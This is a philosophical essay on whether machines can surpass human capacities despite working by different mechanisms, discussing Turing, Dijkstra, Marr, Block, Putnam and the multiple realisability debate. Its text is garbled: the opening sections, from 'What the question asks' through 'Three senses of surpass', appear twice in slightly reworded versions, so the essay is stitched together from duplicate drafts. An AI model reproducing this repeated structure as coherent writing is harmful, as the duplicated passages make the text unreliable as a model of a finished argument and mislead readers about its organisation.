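# Can Machines Surpass Human Capacities, and Does a Difference in Mechanism Decide It?

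## What the question asks

A forklift lifts heavier loads than any weightlifter, though it has no muscles. In a common design, an electric motor drives a pump, and oil under pressure pushes the forks up. Few people would say that the forklift therefore does not really lift, or that it must lift less well than a person. Yet people often reason this way about other machines, especially computers. They argue that because a computer has circuits where a human has neurons, it cannot match or exceed humans at the things humans do with neurons. This inference is the argument from mechanism, where a mechanism is the parts and processes by which a system produces its result. Whether a difference in mechanism rules out superior performance is a question for argument, but finding out whether machines do perform better requires observing them one task at a time.

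### The argument and its missing premise

For an activity X and a means M, the argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: Humans do X by means M.

Premise 2: The machine lacks M.

Conclusion: The machine cannot do X as well as humans do.

Put lifting for X and muscle for M. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument as it stands is invalid. It needs something more:

Premise 3: Only by M can anything do X, or do it as well as humans do.

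The claim that machines can't surpass humans at a task X because they lack the human mechanism M has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger is that nothing without M does X. The weaker is that other mechanisms do X, but worse. People tend to express the weaker claim by calling M the best way to do X, but that doesn't quite rule out a machine surpassing humans. A method can be the best in principle while the people who use it fall well short of what it allows, so a machine with an inferior method may still beat them.

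Whether Premise 3 is true depends on X. It is false of lifting but true of winning a foot race, since a competitor has to run to win one. A similar contrast turns up in the sciences. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes memory as probably "multiply realizable", meaning that physically different things can carry out the same function: humans remember using the hippocampus, bees use mushroom bodies, and silicon chips might one day do the job too. Water is different, because all water is H2O. Polger adds that most theorists leave it to scientists to find out which kinds of thing are like memory and which are like water. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs a reason to believe Premise 3 for the particular X in dispute.

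The premise usually goes unstated. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) comes close to stating it when it defines mimicry as reproducing the observable signs of a capacity without the mechanism the capacity "is ordinarily taken to require". But the capacity may not actually require that mechanism. Someone who had only ever seen people lift things might well conclude, wrongly, that lifting requires muscle.

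One can also make Premise 3 true by writing M into the definition of X, but then the claim that machines fall short only restates the definition. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that if the definition of a mental competence includes facts about its physical implementation in humans, a system that runs on silicon lacks it as a matter of logic, and no test could bear on the question. They discuss large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to treat any difference between such a model's strategy and the human one as a sign that the model lacks real competence, even where it performs as well as people or better. In their view, a model that learns a general procedure for addition can add, and might add better than people do, even if its procedure differs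 from theirs. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, and so would a human who had only memorised the same table.

That last case suggests a more modest premise, which the philosopher Ned Block supplies in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, but that only some ways of producing clever behaviour disqualify it. Jones, for example, plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the games are no evidence of Jones's intelligence. Block also imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as we do, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently from ours. Denying them intelligence on that ground would be "crude human chauvinism". A critic of machines who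 follows Block must therefore show that the machine works in one of the disqualifying ways, not just that it works differently from us.

### Capacity, performance and mechanism

A capacity is an ability to bring about a certain kind of result under stated conditions, such as lifting a load or winning at chess. Philosophers often use "ability" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word for agents and their actions, and uses "power" as the general term for what things and agents can do. Capacity, as defined here, is closer to power, because we can ask how much a forklift can lift without deciding whether it is an agent. In the encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has a general ability to serve, but no chance to use it now. Similarly, a forklift with a flat battery keeps its capacity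 to lift, under the stated condition that someone charges it.

Performance is how well a system exercises a capacity on a given occasion, measured by a stated standard such as speed, accuracy or cost. It can mislead us about the capacity itself. In Millière and Rathkopf's examples, a student who cheats performs well without the capacity, and one who panics performs badly despite having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the example of a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs but fails a test of this because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Machines can also fail for incidental reasons, such as the required answer format. A single result, good or bad, therefore does not prove whether a machine has a capacity.

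The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism that philosophers of science have widely adopted, as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Those parts can be described coarsely or finely. The weightlifter and the forklift have the same mechanism if we say only that each turns stored energy into an upward push, but different mechanisms if we specify muscle fibres in one and a pump and cylinder in the other. Premise 2 ("the machine lacks M") is easiest to defend when M is described finely, while Premise 3 ("only by M") is easiest to defend when M is described coarsely, since perhaps nothing can lift without a source of energy, but plenty of things lift without muscle fibres. The argument works only if a single description of M makes both premises true.

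### Results and processes

Some capacities are defined by their result, so anything that produces the right result has them, however it does so. A machine that gets a crate from the floor to a shelf, for example, can move a load. A mechanical clock tells the time with gears and a digital clock does it with a circuit, and either works for someone who needs to catch a train.

Other capacities are defined by their process, so a system has them only if the outcome comes about in a particular way. Digesting food is an example. A patient on an intravenous drip receives nutrients in the blood, as after a meal, but has digested nothing. Winning a foot race is another example, which Suits (1973) discusses in *The Elements of Sport*. Crossing the finish line first can be described without mentioning any rules, and a runner can do it by cutting across the infield. Winning the race means crossing first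 by permitted means only. Suits makes the same point about boxing, where shooting an opponent is an extremely effective way to put him down for the count of ten but does not win the match. He argues that the rules of a game exist to forbid the most efficient means to its goal, because without such obstacles there would be no game.

A motorcycle cannot win a foot race, however fast it is, because the race must be run on foot. Similarly, if a capacity is defined by the process humans use, a machine that uses a different process cannot surpass them at it. The machine may still surpass humans at achieving the same result, just as a motorcycle reaches the finish line before the runners.

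Definitions can also fix one part of a process and leave the rest open. The rules of chess restrict which moves a player may make but not how the player arrives at them, and as Suits remarks, people can play by mail without touching each other's pieces. Winning at chess is therefore process-defined with respect to legal moves and result-defined with respect to thought.

The hard cases are the mental capacities whose definition is disputed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems, lists ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and defines them by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and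 that the finished proof or painting is only a trace of it.

This second view does not lead directly to the argument from mechanism. Richardson and colleagues distinguish three grades of likeness between a machine and a mind. Weak equivalence is a match in outputs. Strong equivalence is a match in the kind of process, marked by features such as trial and revision or responsiveness to the material, though each system may realise those features in its own way. Hard equivalence is a match in the step-by-step procedure and in the basic operations that carry it out. They ask for strong equivalence and reject hard equivalence as a goal for AI, since a brain and a language model are unlikely to share a procedure and do not need to. They also find that today's AI systems carry out only part of the process, but this finding rests on what the systems do, not on their being made of silicon, and could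 be revised if the systems changed.

A capacity defined by its result may still be beyond machines. The definition allows any means of producing that result, but physical or engineering constraints may leave only one that works.

Differences in mechanism matter when we use machines to explain human beings, which people sometimes confuse with the question of whether machines can surpass them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) observes that an aeroplane cannot do much to explain how birds fly, because it flies by entirely different mechanisms. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) uses the example of two kinds of clock to warn that the same outcome does not show the same workings inside. Both works are about whether machines can serve as models of human beings, and a machine can be useless for that purpose but still outperform every human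 being at the task.

### Three senses of "surpass"

In the narrowest sense, a machine surpasses humans when it beats them at one task, but this doesn't specify which humans. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale on which "superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans, over either a narrow or a general range of tasks. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, though they warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher threshold for superintelligence, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. A machine could be far above the median adult and well below the best specialist, in which case "it surpasses humans" and "it does not"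 would each be partly right.

A second, much stronger claim is that one machine surpasses humans at every task. A single exception would disprove it. This claim is easy to confuse with the weaker one that for every task, there is some machine that beats humans at it. A forklift, a calculator and a clock each outdo people at one task, but none of them outdoes people at all three. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different standard, namely a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Such a system need not be good at everything today, provided that it can learn.

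Lastly, people may mean that a machine has more of some mental property, such as understanding. This is hard to infer from task scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that speaking French is an action and understanding it typically is not, so a test of French measures what a person does with the understanding. Some mental properties may not come in degrees. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, argues that one either is or is not an agent, and that nothing could be a million times more responsible for its actions than a person is. If so, a machine could have agency but could not surpass us in it. Understanding does seem to come in degrees, since a student can understand calculus better in June than in January.

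Much of the argument's appeal, it seems to me fair to suspect, comes from sliding between these senses.

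## What the question asks

A forklift raises heavier loads than any weightlifter, though it has no muscles. In a common design, an electric motor drives a pump, and oil under pressure pushes the forks up. Few people would say that the forklift therefore does not really lift, or that it must lift less well than a person. Yet people often reason this way about other machines, especially computers. They argue that because a computer has circuits where a human has neurons, it cannot match or exceed humans at the things humans do with neurons. This is the argument from mechanism, where "mechanism" means the parts and processes by which a system produces its result. It raises two questions: whether a difference in mechanism rules out superior performance, which is a matter for argument, and whether machines do in fact perform better, which has to be observed one task at a time.

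### The argument and its missing premise

For an activity X and a means M, the argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: Humans do X by means M.

Premise 2: The machine lacks M.

Conclusion: The machine cannot do X as well as humans do.

Put lifting for X and muscle for M. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument as it stands is invalid. It needs something more:

Premise 3: Only by M can anything do X, or do it as well as humans do.

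The claim could be that nothing without M does X at all or, more weakly, that other means do X, but worse. People tend to express the weaker claim by calling M the best way to do X, but that doesn't quite rule out a machine doing X better than people. M can be the best method in principle while the people who use it fall well short of what it allows, and a machine with an inferior method may then beat them.

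Whether Premise 3 is true depends on X. It is false of lifting but true of winning a foot race, because winning one requires running. The sciences offer a similar contrast. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes memory as probably "multiply realizable", which means that physically different things can carry out the same function. Humans remember using the hippocampus, bees use structures called mushroom bodies, and silicon chips might one day do the job too. Water is different, because all water is H2O. Polger adds that most theorists leave it to scientists to find out which kinds of thing are like memory and which are like water. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs to give a reason to believe Premise 3 for the particular X in dispute.

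The premise usually goes unstated. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) comes close to stating it when it defines mere mimicry as reproducing the observable signs of a capacity without the mechanism the capacity "is ordinarily taken to require". The trouble is that a mechanism ordinarily taken to be required may not be. For example, someone who had only ever seen people lift things might well think that lifting requires muscle.

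One can also make Premise 3 true by including M in the definition of X, but then no test could bear on the question. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that if the definition of a mental competence includes facts about its physical implementation in humans, a system that runs on silicon will lack it as a matter of logic. They write about large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to treat any real difference between such a model's strategy and the human one as a sign that the model lacks competence, even where it performs as well as people or better. Suppose a model learns a general procedure for addition that differs from the one people use. In their view, it can add, and it might add better than people do. A model that had only memorised a huge table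 of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. A human who had only memorised the same table would have the same lack of generality.

That last case suggests a more modest premise, which the philosopher Ned Block supplies in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, but claims only that *some* ways of producing clever behaviour disqualify it. Jones, for example, plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the games are no evidence of Jones's intelligence. Block also imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as humans do, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently. Denying them intelligence for that reason, Block says, would be "crude human chauvinism". A critic of machines who follows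 Block must therefore show that the machine works in one of the disqualifying ways, not merely that it works differently from humans.

### Capacity, performance and mechanism

A capacity is an ability to bring about a certain kind of result, such as lifting a load or winning at chess, under stated conditions. Philosophers often use "ability" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word for agents and their actions, and uses "power" as the general term for what things and agents can do. Capacity is closer to power, since we can ask how much a forklift can lift without settling whether it is an agent. In the encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but no chance to use it now. Similarly, a forklift with a flat battery keeps its capacity to lift if the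 stated conditions include charging it.

Performance is how well a system exercises a capacity on a given occasion, judged by a stated standard such as speed, accuracy or cost. It does not always reflect the capacity itself. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who performs well without the capacity by cheating, and one who has the capacity but performs badly because of panic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs, only because she misunderstood the wording of the question. Machines can fail for equally incidental reasons, such as the answer format the tester requires. A single result, good or bad, therefore does not prove whether a machine has a capacity.

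The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon, a minimal definition that philosophers of science have widely adopted. The parts can be described coarsely or finely. The weightlifter and the forklift have the same mechanism on a coarse description, since each turns stored energy into an upward push, but different mechanisms on a fine one, since the weightlifter has muscle fibres and the forklift has a pump and a cylinder. Premise 2 ("the machine lacks M") is easiest to defend when M is described finely. Premise 3 ("only by M") is easiest to defend when M is described coarsely, because perhaps nothing can lift without a source of energy, but plenty of things lift without muscle fibres. The argument works only if a single description of M makes both premises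 true.

### Results and processes

Some capacities are defined by their results, and anything that produces the right outcome has them, whatever means it uses. Moving a load is one such capacity. Anything that gets a crate from the floor to the shelf has moved it. Telling the time is another, and a mechanical clock does it with gears while a digital clock does it with a circuit.

When a capacity is defined by its process, a system has it only if the outcome comes about in a particular way. Digestion is one example. A patient on an intravenous drip receives nutrients in the blood, as after a meal, but has digested nothing. Winning a foot race is another. Suits (1973) points out in *The Elements of Sport* that crossing the finish line first can be described without mentioning any rules, and a runner can do it by cutting across the infield. Winning requires crossing first by permitted means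 only. Suits adds that shooting a boxing opponent is an effective way to put him down for the count of ten, but it does not win the match. For Suits, the rules of a game forbid the most efficient means to its goal, and without such obstacles there would be no game.

A motorcycle cannot win a foot race, even if it reaches the finish line first, because a foot race must be run on foot. Similarly, if a capacity is defined by the process used, a machine that uses a different process cannot surpass humans in that capacity, though it may still get better results.

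Definitions can also fix one part of a process and leave the rest open. The rules of chess restrict which moves a player may make, but not how the player chooses them. As Suits remarks, people can play by mail, with no bodily skill. Winning at chess is thus process-defined with respect to legal moves and result-defined with respect to thought.

The hard cases are mental capacities whose definition is disputed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems, lists ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and defines them by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) instead argues that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished proof or painting is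 only a trace of that activity.

This emphasis on process does not lead Richardson and colleagues to the argument from mechanism. They distinguish three degrees of similarity between a machine and a mind. Weak equivalence is a match in outputs. Hard equivalence is a match in the step-by-step procedure and in the basic operations that carry it out. Strong equivalence lies between the two and requires both systems to go through the same kind of process, with features such as trial and revision or responsiveness to the material, though each may realise those features in its own way. They ask for strong equivalence and reject hard equivalence as a goal for AI, since a brain and a language model are unlikely to share a procedure and don't need to. They also judge that today's AI systems carry out only part of the process. That judgement is based on what the systems do, not on their being made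 of silicon, so it would have to change if what they do changed.

Defining a capacity by its result doesn't guarantee that a machine can have it. The definition allows any means that works, but it may turn out, because of physics or engineering, that only one does.

Differences in mechanism matter when the question is whether machines can serve as models of human beings. That question is easy to confuse with whether machines can surpass human capacities, but a machine that is useless as a model can still outperform every human being at the task. Two papers address the first question. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) observes that an aeroplane flies by entirely different mechanisms from a bird, and so does little to explain how birds fly. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) uses two kinds of clock to warn that things can produce the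 same outcome without working the same way inside.

### Three senses of "surpass"

In the narrowest sense, a machine surpasses humans when it beats them at one task, but this leaves open which humans it must beat. On the scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans, over either a narrow or a general range of tasks. Burnell and colleagues would place a system on the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, though they warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. If a machine scored far above the median adult but well below the best specialist, two people could accept the same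 scores and still disagree about whether it "surpasses humans".

The claim that a machine surpasses humans at every task is much stronger, and a single exception defeats it. It is easily confused with the weaker claim that for every task, some machine beats humans at it. A forklift outdoes people at lifting, a calculator at arithmetic and a clock at keeping time, but none of them outdoes people at all three. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different standard, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Such a system need not be good at everything today, provided that it can learn.

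Lastly, people may mean that a machine has more of some mental property, such as understanding. This is hard to infer from task scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that speaking a sentence of French is an action and understanding one typically is not, so a test of French can only measure what a person does with the understanding. Some mental properties may not come in degrees. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, argues that one either is or is not an agent, and that nothing could be a million times more responsible for its actions. If so, a machine could have agency but could not surpass humans in it. Understanding does seem to come in degrees, since a student can understand calculus better in June than in January.

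Some of the argument's appeal probably comes from confusing these senses. Someone sees that a machine lacks understanding, or at least the human kind, and concludes that it must lose at some task. Enthusiasts make the opposite error when they take one win as proof that machines have surpassed humans in general. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) made three separate and compatible points in a single passage: AI systems outperformed humans on some standard tests, their abilities were uneven across domains, and some scientists argued that they lacked deep conceptual understanding.

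### From "no barrier" to "will surpass"

If Premise 3 is false of some X, a difference in mechanism doesn't prevent a machine from doing X better than humans, but it doesn't follow that any machine will. The Romans had no forklifts, though nothing in the nature of lifting ruled them out. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that even if some aspect of biological reasoning proved very difficult to build into machines, AI might still surpass humanity by doing the same kind of work in a different way. That is a good reason to reject the claim that machines will never surpass humans. To conclude that they will, one must also show that another way exists, that people can find it and afford it, and that they will build it.

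Genewein and colleagues take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but they leave open whether AI progress will level off near human ability or continue past it, and they devote much of their work to what might slow it down. A machine's failure at a task today also does not show that the task requires a particular mechanism, because the machine may lack training, money or time.

People who have thought about the argument from mechanism take five main positions on it:

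- Only the result counts, so that whatever reliably brings about the right outcome has the capacity, and Premise 3 is false wherever another means works.
- Some capacities depend on how a system produces its results, so that a machine could give all the right answers and still, as the philosopher John Searle held, understand nothing.
- A machine cannot exceed the people who make and use it, because whatever it achieves comes from them.
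- Machines have limits that human minds do not, because a system that follows fixed rules will meet problems that it cannot solve and a human mind can.
- A different mechanism gives machines an advantage, because motors and circuits escape limits of speed, size and endurance that bind muscles and neurons.

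## The view that only the result counts

Someone who holds that only the result counts can agree that machines and people work differently. On this view, once we have said what counts as doing a task well, we compare them by what they produce and what it took to produce it, using measures such as speed, accuracy and cost. A difference in mechanism matters only if it affects those measures. A machine's lack of neurons, for example, would count against it only if it made the machine slower, less accurate or more expensive.

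On this view, the mechanism still matters as evidence. If we found a memorised table of sums inside a machine, for example, we would expect the machine to fail on other sums, but only those failures would count against it.

### Turing on aeroplanes and electricity

Much of the case for this view goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human being in another room, and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator can't see, touch or hear them, so looks and strength play no part. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He takes it for granted that the aeroplane wins, but treats appearance and running speed as irrelevant to whether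 something can think.

Turing then raises an objection to his own game. If a man had to pretend to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing calls this objection very strong, but he answers that it need not trouble us if someone does build a machine that plays the game well. Success therefore counts in a machine's favour, though failure doesn't prove that it cannot think.

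This also makes the game a poor measure of superiority. Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. In one of his examples, the answer to 34957 + 70764 comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low. A machine that could add instantly and perfectly might have to hide that ability in order to win. To find out whether machines surpass people, we need tests on which doing better than a person raises the score.

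Turing's remark about electricity bears more directly on the argument from mechanism. He calls it a superstition to attach importance to the fact that computers and the nervous system are both electrical. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, would have been a digital computer made of wheels and cards. Since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, Turing argues, the use of electricity cannot be of theoretical importance. He was dismissing a similarity between machines and brains, but by the same reasoning a difference, such as a machine's lack of electricity, would not affect what the machine can compute.

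The equivalence rests on what Turing calls discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions. It moves to the next position every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A small table describes the wheel completely by giving its next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. A digital computer that stores the table can predict the wheel's every step. It can do the same for any other discrete-state machine, given enough storage and the right program.

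Turing qualifies this with the phrase "considerations of speed apart". He estimates that Babbage's engine would have been about 100 times slower than the computer then running at Manchester, but still faster than a person doing sums by hand. Its wheels would have made it slow without restricting which sums it could do.

### Dijkstra's submarine

The best-known line associated with this view is the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He made it in a 1984 talk, *The threats to computing science*, while complaining that early computing scientists had been unsure what their subject was. In his view, the founders of the field had not helped, because John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and the brain, and Alan Turing had looked for criteria to settle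 whether machines can think.

Dijkstra meant that the question of whether machines can think was not worth asking, though out of context his line can sound like a claim that they do think, in whatever way submarines swim. He was concerned with whether programmers could keep their programs simple enough not to get lost in them. He also did not believe that machines generally outdo people. Later in the same talk he mocks, as a "dogma", the belief that machines can do whatever we can do, only better and cheaper. He had tried in June to order a telephone for September, and the representative was shocked, because he would drop out of the computer after 30 days. He also found that the manuscripts he refereed were invariably worst when prepared on word processors.

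The comparison is still useful because it separates the meaning of a word from the question of performance. We can disagree about whether a submarine swims and still agree on how far and how deep it goes. In *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, Baysan similarly asks whether fish swim if swimming is exactly the kind of thing that people do when they swim. A definition strict enough to exclude submarines may also exclude fish, even though many fish move through water faster than we do.

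### One function in two devices

The philosophical basis for this view is multiple realisability, the idea that the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system. Humans and bees, for example, remember using different brain structures. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reconstructs his argument in two steps: at least some kinds of mental state are multiply realisable, and a multiply realisable kind cannot be identical to any one physical kind. Putnam's main example was pain. If pain were a single kind of brain state, every creature that feels pain would have to share that state, and Putnam thought it very unlikely that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all do.

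Functionalists instead define pain by its causes and effects. Injury causes it, and it leads the sufferer to cry out, nurse the wound and want relief. Anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whatever it is made of. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as economics. Every event an economist describes is a physical event, but the categories economists sort events into need not match any categories in physics.

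Putnam and Fodor were arguing about how the mind relates to the brain, not about whether machines could surpass humans. But if they are right about thinking, the stronger form of Premise 3, that nothing without neurons can think, is false. The weaker form, that things without neurons can think but do it worse, could still be true, because one system can perform the same function much better than another.

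The vision scientist David Marr explained in *Vision* (1982) how two quite different devices can perform the same function. He distinguished three levels at which we need to understand anything that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr shows that addition is the only operation that meets all our expectations of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether we split them into two piles and pay for each separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. These conditions are the same whether the register uses gears or circuits.

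The middle level covers how the device represents numbers and what procedure, or algorithm, it follows. The bottom level is the hardware. Suppose the prices are 27 and 15. In a register with gears, each decimal digit can have a wheel with ten positions. The units wheel turns five places, from 7 to 2. As it passes from 9 to 0, its tooth pushes the tens wheel from 2 to 3. The tens wheel then turns one more place, for the 1 in 15, and the register shows 42.

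An electronic register can follow the same decimal procedure with transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. It can instead use binary, in which 27 is 11011 and 15 is 1111. Its circuits then add the columns from right to left. Counting any carry, two 1s in a column give 0 and carry 1, and three 1s give 1 and carry 1. The answer is 101010, or 42 in decimal.

Both registers add, and their totals are equally correct. Someone who said the electronic one can't add because it has no wheels would be treating a difference in hardware as a difference in function. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses by a procedure that cannot lose, so a human opponent can at best draw.

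Marr uses the three levels to answer a then-popular version of the argument from mechanism. The brain does many things at once (in parallel), while a conventional computer does them one after another (serially), and people inferred that computers could not perform the brain's tasks. Marr replies that a parallel program can be rewritten as a serial one, so the difference does not show that a computer could not perform the same tasks. Like Turing's equivalence, this reply does not address speed, since a serial machine may need many more steps.

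Marr does think hardware matters, however. He calls the three levels "coupled, but only loosely", and notes that some algorithms suit some materials better than others. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because nerve fibres can grow in three dimensions. The computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as switching elements, because manufacturers laid wires more or less in two dimensions, and serial methods often suited them better.

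### Doing the same work differently

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would ruin the world, use the same idea to explain why people underestimate machines. In *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, on the book's website, they argue that when we know only one way that something works, we easily imagine it has to work that way. Someone who had seen birds but no aeroplanes might think anything that flies must flap its wings, and someone who had seen only human arms might expect a robot arm to bleed when cut.

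Their most detailed example is the neuron. After firing, a neuron has to reset by moving millions of potassium ions through its membrane, which takes about a millisecond. A transistor can operate at 800 gigahertz, about eight hundred million times faster. Someone who knew only brains might suppose instead that any small computing element needs a rest like the neuron's, because otherwise evolution would have built faster ones. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the gap by noting that a neuron, unlike a transistor, has to be a living cell, with a firing mechanism built out of cell parts and powered by nutrients from the blood. We can't judge how well a whole system thinks from the speed of one component, but the example does show that other computing elements need not share the neuron's limits.

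In a footnote they concede that some lessons carry over, since we can learn something about aerodynamics from birds and about joints from arms. They also conclude that if AI works in a completely different way from us, we can't assume that it will behave like us. Elsewhere on If Anyone Builds It, they write that what matters is whether machines become able to predict and steer the world. They cite the chess computer Deep Blue, which found winning moves by very different means from its human opponent's.

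Aeroplanes, robot arms and transistors are cases where engineers found another way, and the projects that never worked are easy to forget. But a list of differences doesn't show that there is no other way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* illustrates this with a parody. One character lists features of the brain that have no obvious counterpart in deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Another responds with a similar list for flight, beginning with the fact that birds flap while flying machines have propellers and fixed wings. A machine can differ from birds in all the ways on such a list and still fly well.

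### How function constrains material

Critics of multiple realisability reply that its defenders have made multiple realisation look too easy. A corkscrew has to be hard enough to enter a cork and strong enough to pull it out, so most materials would not work. Polger and the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro have pressed this kind of objection for years. In *Evidence and Modality*, they recall that Shapiro earlier contrasted multiple realisation with a "mental constraint thesis", which holds that there are strong constraints on what can realise a mind.

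Part of their case is about what should count as a different way of doing the same thing. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, they accept that a digital watch and an analogue watch are two realisations of a watch, because they perform the same function by different mechanisms. Two analogue watches that differ only in the length of the minute hand are not, because the difference is too slight, and an hourglass is too unlike a watch to count as one. Shapiro had similarly argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realisations, because both have the same properties that matter for pulling corks.

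Shapiro turned this into a dilemma. If two devices share the properties that matter to their function, they don't really perform it in different ways. If they share few or none of those properties, scientists will find little to say about both beyond such "numbingly dull" truths as that all mousetraps can be used to catch mice. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single science of minds, whatever they are made of, but a smaller one for someone comparing results. We can still ask whether one mousetrap catches more mice than another, even if the two have nothing else of interest in common.

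Researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could see. Sceptics, Polger reports, point out that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their hearing cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. People who recover an ability after brain damage also tend to perform worse than before. In these cases the substitute does the job less well, as the weaker form of Premise 3 would have it. But in each of them, brain tissue took over a job that other tissue normally does, so we can't infer from them how well a device designed for the job would perform.

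The critics also question the step from "the mind computes" to "the mind could run on anything". Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, argue that it depends on an ambiguity in the word "abstract". A computer considered as a mathematical object has no material and may have unlimited memory, which no physical machine has. A physical computer is abstract only in the sense that we can describe it while leaving out details. We can describe a ball rolling down a slope in the same way, and nobody concludes that the rolling is multiply realised. A physical system's abilities depend on the causal properties of its materials, and leaving those out of a description doesn't change them.

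The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends the step by distinguishing computing from catching mice. A mousetrap can work in several ways, but it has to deal with actual mice. A computation can use any medium that varies in the right way, so even its inputs and outputs could be voltages or wheel positions. Polger and Shapiro object that Piccinini defines this independence of medium in terms of multiple realisability, and so assumes what he needs to prove. Their objection applies to minds, because it is disputed whether thinking is this kind of computation, but not to the cash registers, since we know that both add.

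Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the brain's chemistry does several jobs at once. ATP, for example, carries energy within cells and also serves as a signal between them. A replacement part would have to reproduce all these roles together, which leaves far fewer candidates than the standard examples suggest. In Cao's view, Putnam's bet looked good when people thought of neurons as passing simple on-or-off electrical signals.

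Unlike Turing, Cao also takes speed into account. How fast a creature responds is part of what it does, and a simulation can be possible in theory but infeasible in practice. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Cao grants that the answer to a problem can be spoken, printed, acted out or given in any other form, but denies that this makes the process of solving it independent of the material that carries it out.

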